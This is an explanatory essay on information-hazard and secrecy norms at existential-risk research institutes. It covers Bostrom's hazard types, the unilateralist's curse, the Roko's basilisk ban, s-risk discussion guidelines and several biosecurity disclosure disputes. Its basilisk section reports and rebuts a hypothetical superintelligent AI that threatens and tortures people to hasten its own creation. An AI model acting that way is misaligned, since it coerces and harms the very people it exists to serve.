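# Secrecy and information-hazard norms inside existential-risk research organizations

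## What an information hazard is, and why a research institute might keep quiet

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A handful of institutes are devoted to studying these risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, founded in 2000, works on the dangers of artificial intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied threats from biology and AI, among others, from 2005 to 2024, and Cambridge has had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012. Most people at these institutes are researchers, who normally have a duty to publish. As Navaie (2026) recalls in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the sociologist Robert Merton counted the open sharing of findings and organised scepticism among the basic norms of science. Scepticism depends on openness, since colleagues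 can only challenge a result they have seen. But the duty to publish is awkward for an institute that studies catastrophes, because a careful account of where humanity is most vulnerable helps people who want to cause harm as well as those trying to prevent it.

### True information that does harm

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Oxford institute. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A finding can be an information hazard and still be well worth publishing, and Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response was to ignore the hazard.

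He listed more than thirty types, but the institutes' disputes mostly involve four. A school exam illustrates three of them. The answer key to next week's exam is a data hazard because the harm comes from specific details. An idea hazard is a general thought that can do harm without such details, such as the thought that the teacher may reuse last year's questions. A pupil who thinks of this can work out the rest. If past papers have sat unnoticed for years on an open library shelf, a notice forbidding pupils to consult them creates an attention hazard, because it draws pupils to the shelf even though it reveals no secret.

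Bostrom's own examples are more serious. The blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard, and the bare idea that fission could drive a bomb was an idea hazard, as was the demonstration that such a bomb worked. Attention hazards exist because someone looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of options to search, and a warning narrows the search. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful and started developing its own.

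The fourth type harms the person who hears the information. Bostrom's father used to avoid the news so that he could watch a recorded football match without knowing the score, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen it live, could never quite resist hinting at the result. Bostrom calls this a spoiler hazard. It belongs to a wider class of hazards in which knowledge directly disappoints or distresses people, with no enemy involved.

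An institute that ranks dangers can hardly avoid attention hazards. Bostrom acknowledged that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he hoped it would do more good. A clumsy attempt to suppress information also draws attention to it. The British government made *Spycatcher*, a memoir Bostrom describes as rather dull, a bestseller by trying to ban it. Researchers sometimes compromise by publishing their work without the dangerous parts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can help people with little training in biology match or exceed experts on the tasks it tested. The researchers classed this result as a potential attention hazard but published it because they judged that concealment would hold back the development of safeguards. They omitted all operational detail.

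### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several well-meaning groups discover the same harmful result, and any of them can publish it without asking the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the result will be published more often than it should be, even if every group judges carefully.

The arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability that a group wrongly judges the result safe and publishes it. The group keeps quiet with probability 1 − p. If n groups judge independently, all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that somebody publishes is

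1 − (1 − p)^n

If each group has a 10% chance of mistakenly publishing (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one does is about 41% with five groups and about 88% with twenty. The risk grows with the number of groups, even though each group is as careful as before.

In the full model, p depends on how harmful the result is. Each group's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error, and the group publishes if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, p is about 16%, and four groups are enough to bring the chance of publication to about a half. The groups are not optimistic in general, and the average of their estimates may be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines whether the result is published. The more groups there are, the further the highest estimate tends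 to lie above the truth. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates the value of the goods wins and overpays.

Bostrom and colleagues give some real cases. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released European rabbits. One grazier, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859 for hunting, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1979 staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together and printed the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps four governments knew and had each chosen to keep secret. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy shielded a small security elite from public scrutiny. Their decision was much less clearly a mistake than Austin's.

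The formula also gives an institute a reason to tell as few people as possible, because each new confidant who could publish alone adds one to n. A mistaken release is also hard to reverse. In a comment quoted in the charity incubator Nonlinear's notes on information hazards, Gregory Lewis points out that disclosing a secret is far easier than making something secret again.

This assumes that the groups err independently, but real groups read the same papers and often know each other. If they all relied on a single assessment, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a mistaken release would stay at p = 10% however many groups there were. Suppose instead that twenty groups share one assessment half the time and judge independently the other half. The chance is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 88%, or about 49%. Correlated judgement therefore weakens the curse, but it weakens the remedy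 even more.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone for the common good should make themselves less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. One way is for the groups to share evidence and arguments until they agree. With a dangerous finding, this may fail from the start, because telling the other groups can itself be the disclosure in dispute.

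Groups that cannot talk to each other can still correct for overoptimism. A group's decision to publish makes a difference only if all the others have chosen silence, and in that case it is probably the most optimistic of them, so it should lower its estimate of the release's value. If the true values of possible releases are distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a lone group does best to publish whenever its estimate exceeds 0. The best threshold rises to 0.54 with two groups and 1 with four.

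*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people often cite the unilateralist's curse as if it applied to everyone, when it holds only for groups that act naively on their own impression. Fully rational groups would not all stay silent, however. If they always did, the others' silence would carry no information, and each group would again have reason to trust its own judgement and publish. In the equilibrium the post derives, each group with a favourable impression publishes with a fixed probability, which is about 15% for fifteen groups whose impressions are right 75% of the time. The objection is correct, but the remaining error is still large. In this example, fifteen naive groups would release a harmful paper 99% of the time, and fifteen rational ones would do so about 43% of the time. The rational groups would also leave a good paper unpublished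 about 18% of the time.

If the same fifteen groups voted, the majority would choose wrongly only about 2% of the time. With five groups and p = 0.1, voting cuts the error rate from 41% to less than 1%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups "comply in action, defy in thought", deferring to a majority or to existing laws and institutions while keeping their own opinions. A simple majority matters because when one member can block everyone else, as under rules that require unanimous consent, the curse works in reverse, and the group acts too rarely.

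The vote performs so well because it averages out separate mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If all five groups took their view from the same source, the majority would be wrong 10% of the time, as often as one group alone. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of a population in which 90% hold whatever opinion a certain guru holds. Acting on the majority opinion there amounts to following one man. The commenter adds that a group that discourages dissent to prevent rash action also loses the independent views that would make its agreement meaningful.

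The natural answer is to let more people vote on whether to release a finding, but secrecy makes this difficult. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), points out that outsiders cannot judge whether a finding is too dangerous to release unless somebody tells them what it is. It suggests that insiders could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. This is better than nothing, but any blind spots the insiders share could affect what they imagine.

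Bostrom and colleagues also concede that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. The main text of *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argues that fear of punishment, loyalty and habit already hold back most people who might act alone, so a further rule against acting alone would slow progress in general. This seems right for science as a whole, but the argument is weaker for a narrow class of results where one release could do enormous and permanent harm and where scientists gain credit for being first. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the laboratory re-creation of an extinct relative of smallpox had been such a case.

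### What goes into the decision

An institute deciding whether to publish a finding has to weigh how much it would help bad actors, how much it would help defenders, how soon someone else would find it anyway, and what everyone loses if nobody outside the institute can check it.

When judging how much a finding would help bad actors, Lewis and colleagues count only what it adds to widely available knowledge. Many dangerous projects need several pieces of knowledge, and the piece that is hardest to find matters most. The risk also depends on who the bad actors are. A state with a large weapons programme would probably discover an easy insight unaided, so publishing it adds little risk and may help defenders a good deal. But publishing even an easy insight is risky if the bad actors are a large number of unskilled would-be attackers, who might never discover it themselves.

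Independent rediscovery limits what silence can achieve, since it buys a delay and no more. A crude formula holds the four considerations together. Let b be the expected harm per year from bad actors who have the finding, d the harm per year that defenders could prevent if they had it, T the number of years until someone else publishes it, and e the cost of leaving errors in it uncorrected. Silence is then worth roughly

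(b − d) × T − e

If T is short, silence gains little, even for a frightening finding, and e may outweigh that gain. Automated research probably shortens T. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises the related worry that AI systems that produce new knowledge quickly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible. If T is long, silence is better only if b exceeds d, and nobody can measure either with much confidence. Lewis and colleagues treat that uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. Bostrom's reminder that ignorance is also dangerous, often more so than knowledge, is a reason for openness.

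An institute can also share its work selectively. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends that research organisations share as much as they can but give the most sensitive details only to vetted experts and authorities. This tiered access lowers e without raising b to its full value, provided that the experts are independent enough to disagree.

The term e is the easiest to overlook, because an institute never sees the corrections it would have received. It covers three harms, one of which is slower error correction. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and with the journal's agreement they withheld its genetic sequence. This also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. Lewis and colleagues report that when other laboratories eventually received samples, their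 tests contradicted both the claim about the antitoxins and the claim about how different the toxin was. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it first appeared.

Reduced outside scrutiny harms an institute's conduct more than its results. Donors and critics cannot tell an institute that is withholding something important from one that has little to show. Bostrom himself quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that in a culture of secrecy, access to deeper secrets brings status and power, which gives insiders private reasons to think secrecy necessary. But publication does not guarantee scrutiny. Navaie checked ten published papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and found none that cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim. The sample is small and Navaie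 coded it alone, but it suggests that publishing a result lets outsiders check it without giving them much reason to.

The remaining drawback of secrecy is insular reasoning. An essay summarised by Nonlinear argues that a secret project cuts itself off from people who would point out its flaws, and that whoever has the most influence then tends to win its internal disputes. Corey Wood, who compiled the summaries, objected that the essay gave no examples and that private companies develop products in secret without obviously decaying in this way. Florian Dorner replied in the same notes that companies can tell from their profits when they are failing. An institute working to prevent extinction has no such signal, and after some years of talking mainly to each other, its staff may come to share the same mistakes about which findings are dangerous.

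## Banning an idea: Roko's basilisk in 2010 and later guidelines on discussing extreme suffering

The best-known attempt to suppress an idea in this field began in July 2010, when a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who had known about it and failed to help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject from the site for several years.

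If Roko was right, just reading the argument put a person in danger. Readers therefore compared it to a basilisk, the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which vandals spray a mind-destroying image on walls.

### The argument and its premises

According to *Roko's basilisk*, a reference entry on LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, Roko built on a puzzle about cooperation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, recommends it. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice, so the only possible payoffs are $10 each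 or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky had devised an alternative, timeless decision theory, which accounts for such correlations even when neither choice causes the other. Two agents who follow it can cooperate without ever meeting, even if they live at different times, provided each knows how the other reasons.

Roko noticed that this seemed to make threats possible too. Suppose Alice can predict exactly how Bob, who has not been born yet, will behave. If Bob will do things Alice hates unless she leaves him money, she has a reason to leave it. Roko replaced Bob with a superintelligent AI designed to carry out what humanity would want on reflection. Such an AI would do a great deal of good, so it would have a reason to hasten its own creation. It might therefore commit itself to punishing anyone who had known about existential risk but had not given all their disposable income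 to reducing it. The main targets would be people who had thought about the argument, since they could best predict the AI's reasoning. Roko meant this as a reason never to build an AI of that kind, though many later retellings presented it as a plea for donations.

Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) identifies at least four premises behind the argument. Such an AI has to exist one day, and it has to be willing to torture people despite having humane goals. It also has to be able to reach people who may be long dead, usually by torturing a copy of them, which threatens you only if you regard the copy as yourself. Finally, you have to know the AI's reasoning well enough for its threat to affect your choice, and the AI has to carry out the threat.

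Most people who have examined the argument reject it, chiefly because the AI would have no reason to carry out its threat. Once the AI exists, the past is fixed, and torture would only waste resources. Timeless decision theory weakens this objection because it allows agents to keep commitments that no longer benefit them. But Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and the AI never carried it out. Ruling out a bluff would require very detailed knowledge of the AI, which he thought nobody had.

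People can also make threats unprofitable by refusing to give in to them. In a later discussion of bargaining, Yudkowsky imagined two players who must agree on how to split a sum of money or both get nothing. If the other player demands $6 where $5 would be fair, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then yields slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so the other player gains nothing by making it. Nobody has proved that this kind of policy defeats every form of blackmail, so the case against the basilisk is strong but informal.

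### Why Yudkowsky deleted it

In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky told Roko "Listen to me very closely, you idiot" and went on partly in capital letters. He wrote that people should not think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive, because only such thinking could give them one. He said he was banning the post so that it would not give people nightmares or encourage distant superintelligences to carry out their threats. Roko had mentioned that one person at the institute was having nightmares. Many readers concluded that Yudkowsky believed the argument.

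Yudkowsky later gave a different account on Reddit. He wrote that he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong, but feared that somebody might find a variant that worked among the many similar ideas. He believed none of these ideas could benefit anyone, so even a small chance of harm was enough reason to delete the post. He was also indignant that Roko had posted the idea publicly while thinking it might endanger readers. He called his outburst foolish and regretted not making clear that he disagreed with Roko.

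The original comment partly supports the later account. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone, himself included, knew enough about such an AI for the blackmail to work. But he also warned that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things", and he never said plainly that the argument failed. The later account is probably accurate about what he believed, but readers in 2010 had good reason to believe his warning.

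### What the ban did

Suppressing information often publicises it, which is known as the Streisand effect. For some months people called Roko's argument "the Forbidden Post", according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site that criticises pseudoscience and fringe movements. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor there wrote that LessWrong's members "really do believe" the idea. RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years, because LessWrong's users could not explain on their own site what Roko had argued or why they rejected it.

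In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Slate's writer asserted that at least some LessWrong members accepted all its premises. The Alignment Forum entry objects that neither Slate nor anyone else offered evidence for this apart from the ban. The objection is fair, though it comes from the community under attack. Yudkowsky tried to correct the story on Reddit's xkcd forum, where moderators temporarily removed his comment. In *Today’s xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the episode, one user remarked that Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki when he had censored discussion of it on LessWrong for years.

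The press kept retelling the story. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* introduced the basilisk through the couple's relationship, and IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* reported that Roko too came to regret the post. The scholarly article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* cites RationalWiki's copy of the original text and notes that LessWrong had deleted it. More recently, the blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* used the basilisk to attack Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describing it as a "belief" from his website.

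The post was already public when Yudkowsky acted, so deleting it could achieve little. Other people had copies, and he controlled only LessWrong, where the people best able to refute the argument gathered. The ban therefore stopped them from refuting it there while the argument continued to circulate elsewhere. Yudkowsky held that experts should never discuss such a hazard, even to explain why it fails, in case somebody finds a way to repair it. This is sensible when only a few people have heard the idea, but once a national magazine has printed it, readers are left to assume that silent experts have no answer.

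Successful suppression leaves little trace, so the famous cases are mostly failures and don't show that suppression never works. If Yudkowsky had quietly removed Roko's post and written to him privately, few people might ever have heard of it. His public outburst created an attention hazard that the post alone probably would not have.

### Guidelines on discussing extreme suffering

Nine years later, the Effective Altruism Foundation, then based in Berlin, tried persuasion. Its research group later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The foundation worked on s-risks, which DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Many people who work on s-risks think that reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Someone who holds that view and also expects the future to contain more suffering than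 happiness may conclude that human extinction would be good.

The foundation feared that someone might act on that conclusion. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges et al., 2019) identifies three beliefs that are dangerous in combination: that the future will probably be bad overall, that one should maximise expected value by one's own judgement whatever others think, and that one should act on unusual ideas. The foundation already argued against the second belief. It did not want to discourage the third, which it saw as central to effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It therefore decided to promote the first belief less.

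The foundation encouraged people to write about ways of reducing s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". It advised those who did discuss the wider question to go beyond academic norms and include some of the best arguments against their own position. It also advised them to use graphic descriptions of suffering sparingly and, before publishing, to imagine what their least sophisticated reader might conclude. They could also circulate risky material privately among researchers. The advice covered everything from social media to scholarly publications. Vollmer and colleagues still told writers not to lie or distort their views, and to choose honesty if it conflicted with cooperation.

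Besides worrying about violence, they expected that a reputation for extremism would shut them out of AI alignment work. They thought cooperation would bring joint retreats with leading researchers and better access to large donors.

The guidelines were half of an exchange in which Nick Beckstead wrote a companion document for people more hopeful about the future. He was then a programme officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of effective altruist work. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked them to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a terrible future, and to point out where their claims depended on assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject. Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were among those who endorsed the document, which Beckstead wrote "was not intended for publication".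 In July 2019 the Open Philanthropy Project awarded the foundation $1 million over two years, and Beckstead was one of the two staff members who investigated the grant.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019), who had worked for the foundation's research group, objected publicly that October. Stefan Torges, the foundation's co-director, had shown him both documents in July, and Knutsson understood from him that the foundation's guidelines bound anyone it employed or funded. Knutsson was also told, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed them. A journal had recently accepted his paper "The World Destruction Argument", which challenges ethical views of the kind Beckstead and Bostrom hold. Torges asked whether he had considered changing its title or abstract and offered to help. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the matter. Knutsson thought a funder's employee and a grant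 recipient had secretly coordinated which philosophical views people should promote, though he did not accuse the foundation's staff of malice.

Knutsson also gathered from a conversation that the foundation might not have received the grant if it had not written the guidelines. He reports that when he asked the Open Philanthropy Project about this, it replied that it had nothing to add to its page about the grant, which did not answer the question. Torges told Knutsson that he could not share further information, and later that the foundation did not want to engage with him on the issue. The best evidence comes from the recipient. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) says that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gives the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. This shows that the organisation saw a connection between the guidelines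 and its funding, though not that the grant was conditional on them.

Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation, because Beckstead, Bostrom and their colleagues had themselves promoted views close to utilitarianism, which critics say would permit killing everyone if happier beings took their place. He thought they more likely had several motives, and suggested that Beckstead may have seen the grant as an opportunity to suppress competing ethical views. Knutsson offered no direct evidence of this, and Beckstead had asked the optimists to discuss moral uncertainty and the unilateralist's curse to discourage extremism. But only the pessimists were advised to leave out their central claim about the future.

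A commenter on the forum post *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020* made a similar complaint. The commenter argued that people who value happiness and suffering equally already have reason to worry about terrible futures, so they give up little by mentioning them, whereas the suffering-focused side was expected to undermine its own views. Jonas Vollmer, another of the foundation's directors, replied that both documents recommended discussing moral uncertainty, that balanced arguments would persuade more people, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The commenter accepted that the exchange might be fair but still thought the two sides were treating each other's concerns differently.

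The foundation published its guidelines in December 2019, two months after Knutsson's essay. It admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and that publishing the full text sooner would have been worth the time. There had been little reason to keep the guidelines private, and doing so made a defensible policy look like a secret deal. Although an argument that extinction would be good might conceivably inspire violence, advice to be balanced and careful is hardly dangerous.

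Nobody can say whether the guidelines prevented any violence, and Vollmer and colleagues knew of no earlier cases of such violence. The guidelines' effect on philosophy is about as hard to measure, since an author who drops an argument leaves no record of it. The subject remained open to debate. Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), which weighs extinction risks against s-risks, appeared in an academic journal, and someone recommended it on the Effective Altruism Forum within about a week.

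## The Future of Humanity Institute's study of hazardous biology

Biology is easier to learn from than Roko's argument or an essay welcoming human extinction. Nobody can test whether those would have hurt anyone, but several laboratories have produced results that looked dangerous, and later work sometimes showed how dangerous they were. Much of the thinking about such cases came from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 with three years of funding, had about 40 staff at its peak and closed in April 2024. Bostrom wrote his typology of information hazards there, and his colleague Anders Sandberg helped him work out the unilateralist's curse.

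Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute's researchers then applied this theory to biotechnology. The main result was the 2018 paper on information hazards by Gregory Lewis and four co-authors. All of them worked at the institute except Gigi Gronvall, who was at Johns Hopkins University.

### Why openness and secrecy do not form a single scale

Lewis and colleagues argue that withholding a risky finding may not improve safety, because scientists who have never heard of a danger may recreate it by accident, and people who build defences cannot prepare for it. They therefore reject the common view that each step from full publication towards full secrecy gives up some scientific progress in return for some safety. Openness can also increase risk when the information seems harmless. For example, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda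 to start its own biological weapons programme.

A list of forbidden subjects would not solve the problem, since most biological knowledge has both good and bad uses. Knowing how a common medicine works helps doctors, but it might also help someone trying to make the medicine ineffective. The US government nevertheless relied on lists in its rules on dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research that someone could misapply, with little or no change, to do serious harm. The rules of the time covered seven types of experiment. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, note that they applied to only 15 microbes and toxins, and only at institutions with federal funding.

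Lewis and colleagues would rather ask who gains from each way of releasing information than place it on a scale from secrecy to openness. A position on that scale does not show who will use the information, and the same finding may help a rogue state while being useless to a lone terrorist. The scale still has some relevance because an editor must decide how much to print.

They first recommend that researchers look for hazards before anyone does the experiment, when they can still change or drop the project. Researchers should be especially wary of information that can substitute for something an attacker lacks, such as money or skill. They should also consider how the hazard will grow as techniques become cheaper. Next, they should describe the worst realistic scenario and compare how much the finding would help people cause it with how much it would help others stop it.

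Finally, whoever releases the finding should do so in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. This might mean checking readers' identities, or publishing a result without pointing out how someone could misuse it. Lewis and colleagues also mention leaving the work in language that only specialists understand, though they admit that this protection may not last. Language models that explain technical papers to novices have since weakened it further.

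### Mousepox and bird flu

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might be able to make a smallpox virus that overcame the vaccine. The Australian government decided that publishing the result was safer than withholding it, largely because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without foreseeing the effect.

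Some critics thought the paper could only endanger the public. Another group at the same institution argued that specialists could have predicted the outcome, so nobody should have done the experiment. If so, a capable state would have learned little from the paper, though less expert readers may have learned a good deal. Other experts welcomed the paper for showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues lean towards caution because they think the paper supplied a large part of what an attacker would need to know, and that the worst outcome would threaten civilisation. Publishing to raise the alarm may therefore need a stronger justification.

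There were also stories of researchers who got an alarming result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, the public record consists mostly of teams that chose to disclose their results, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

The bird flu dispute began in September 2011, when Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 virus contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. The US government had funded the research, and its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the full methods. After months of argument, the researchers briefed the board and clarified their manuscripts, and the board changed its mind. One paper appeared in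 full in May 2012 and the other in June.

The board had proposed a middle course between open publication and classification, which US policy hardly allowed. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a presidential directive of 1985 left fundamental research either open or classified. Classifying the flu work was impractical because the researchers had done it in an unclassified setting. The Dutch government tried to use export controls instead. If the journals had removed the methods, there would have been no agreed way to pass them to the scientists who monitor bird flu.

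Those scientists had a strong claim to the information. Of 860 people with confirmed H5N1 infections between 2003 and 2018, 454 died, and knowing which mutations to look for could give early warning of a pandemic. Lewis and colleagues therefore count nature among the bad actors. Publishing the mutations helps a human attacker, while withholding them weakens defenses against the natural virus, and no position between openness and secrecy disadvantages both. The board also took up the question late, after Fouchier had already spoken in public, and the dispute itself revealed which experiments the experts feared.

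### Botulinum toxin "H"

The botulinum case is the best available test of how secrecy affects error correction, because researchers eventually settled whether existing antitoxins could neutralise the toxin. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health found the toxin in a sample from a sick baby. They called it type H, the first new type in more than 40 years, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published their papers in October 2013. *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, reported that the plan was to publish the withheld genetic sequence once someone developed an antitoxin.

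The department told the media that federal agencies had asked for the omission. It withdrew that claim after an investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014). Arnon had met officials from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and other agencies in May 2012. Robert Tauxe of the CDC understood that they had not recommended withholding the sequence. They wanted the bacterium itself, to test the antitoxin in the national stockpile against it. The CDC had first asked for it in 2011. In September 2012 an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon that if the "unproductive conversations" continued, he would declare defeat. The CDC received the bacterium in January 2014.

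One scientist, Arnon, decided to withhold the sequence, and the journal's editors consented. An outside reviewer had advised them against it, calling the omission "unprecedented" and saying the paper had little value without the sequence. The reviewer agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, but suggested publishing everything after a year or two. Arnon's team deleted emails and kept the sequence off hard drives in case of hacking. He also encouraged the editors to defend the omission in print, because anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law.

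Other specialists asked for the sequence or the strain but received neither. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel suspected that type H was only a hybrid of known types, and said even part of the sequence would have improved diagnostic tests. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin wrote to the journal that nobody could properly evaluate the discovery without access to the materials. The California department declined to reply. The editors answered that they had never meant to keep the information from reputable scientists and had expected the discoverers to share it.

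About eleven months after the CDC received the strain, NPR's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) reported that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. The toxin was a hybrid, as Rummel had suspected. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence the same month. The CDC and the University of Wisconsin published a full study, with Johnson as a co-author, in June 2015.

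Restricted access to the strain delayed the discovery that an existing antitoxin worked. If the CDC had received the strain at the end of 2011 and worked at the same pace, it would have known this by late 2012, almost a year before the journal announced a toxin with no treatment. The secrecy was supposed to end once an antitoxin existed, but it kept people from finding out that the stockpile already held one.

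Lewis and colleagues blame restrictions on both the toxin and its sequence, but lack of access to the strain seems to have mattered more. Testing the antitoxin required a supply of the toxin, and the simplest source was the bacterium. Johnson said that his laboratory could have made and studied the toxin if it had had the gene, and the sequence would have shown sooner that the toxin was a hybrid. Even so, a journal can leave out a sequence while the discoverer sends the strain to laboratories with security clearance. The case is therefore stronger evidence against refusing to share with anyone than against leaving details out of publications.

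Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity advisory board, drew much the same distinction in a commentary on the 2015 study. CIDRAP's *Study* reports that he praised the California team for noticing the danger and the journal for removing the sequence from the published version. But he thought other laboratories could have received the strain before publication, and the sequence under confidential agreements. Because they did not, scientists had to determine the sequence again. Keim suggested giving such data to a neutral third party, or setting a date by which the discoverers must release it, so that nobody could use security as an excuse to hold back competitors.

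Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the California team had used an older military antitoxin that might have been weaker. Later papers partly corrected the reassuring news of 2014. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review, reports that existing antitoxins neutralise the toxin much less efficiently than they do the familiar types. Fan, Barash, Arnon and colleagues concluded in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019) that a single standard dose might not be enough for some patients. It took several laboratories with access to the material to establish that the discoverers were wrong that no antitoxin worked but right that the toxin was unusual.

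It is harder to say what the secrecy prevented. Leonard Smith of the US Army's infectious-disease institute, a friend of Arnon, answered "I don't know" when NPR asked whether the fears of misuse were justified. Lewis and colleagues think the worst realistic outcome was a new terrorist weapon, not a global catastrophe, since past weapons programmes struggled to cause mass casualties even with very lethal toxins. They conclude that at least limited disclosure may be better on balance. Withholding the sequence from the public for a year looks defensible on this evidence, but keeping the strain from the CDC for more than two years does not.

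### Horsepox

By the summer of 2016, David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta had re-created horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, paid for the work because it wanted the virus for vaccine research. Horsepox does not make people ill, but the researchers acknowledge that the same approach could produce smallpox.

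In February 2018 Lewis asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, and imagined one scientist out of 100 pursuing research that ought to be left alone. If each of 100 independent laboratories has a 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A similar problem arises in publishing, because an author can keep submitting a paper until one journal accepts it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reports that two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. Journals reject papers for many reasons, so this does not prove that two editors saw a danger that a third missed.

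Sharing evidence is one remedy for the curse, and it might have worked here. Seth Lederman of Tonix told NPR (2018) that he would not have been interested in synthesising the virus if he had known that a natural sample was available. The CDC had one, and Evans had tracked it down in 2014. The CDC might not have supplied it to a company, but the main reason for the project rested on a mistake that a conversation between the scientist and his funder could have corrected. Evans discussed the work at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, more than a year before publication but after the virus had been synthesised.

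Coyne's *Horsepox* (2018) introduced a debate on the case in the journal *PLOS Pathogens*. The scientists, Noyce and Evans, defended their work there as a warning in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They argued that synthetic biology can now probably recreate any virus, so locking up the known smallpox stocks in Russia and the United States, as governments had relied on doing, no longer guaranteed that the disease would stay extinct. They thought the agencies responsible for smallpox needed to know this.

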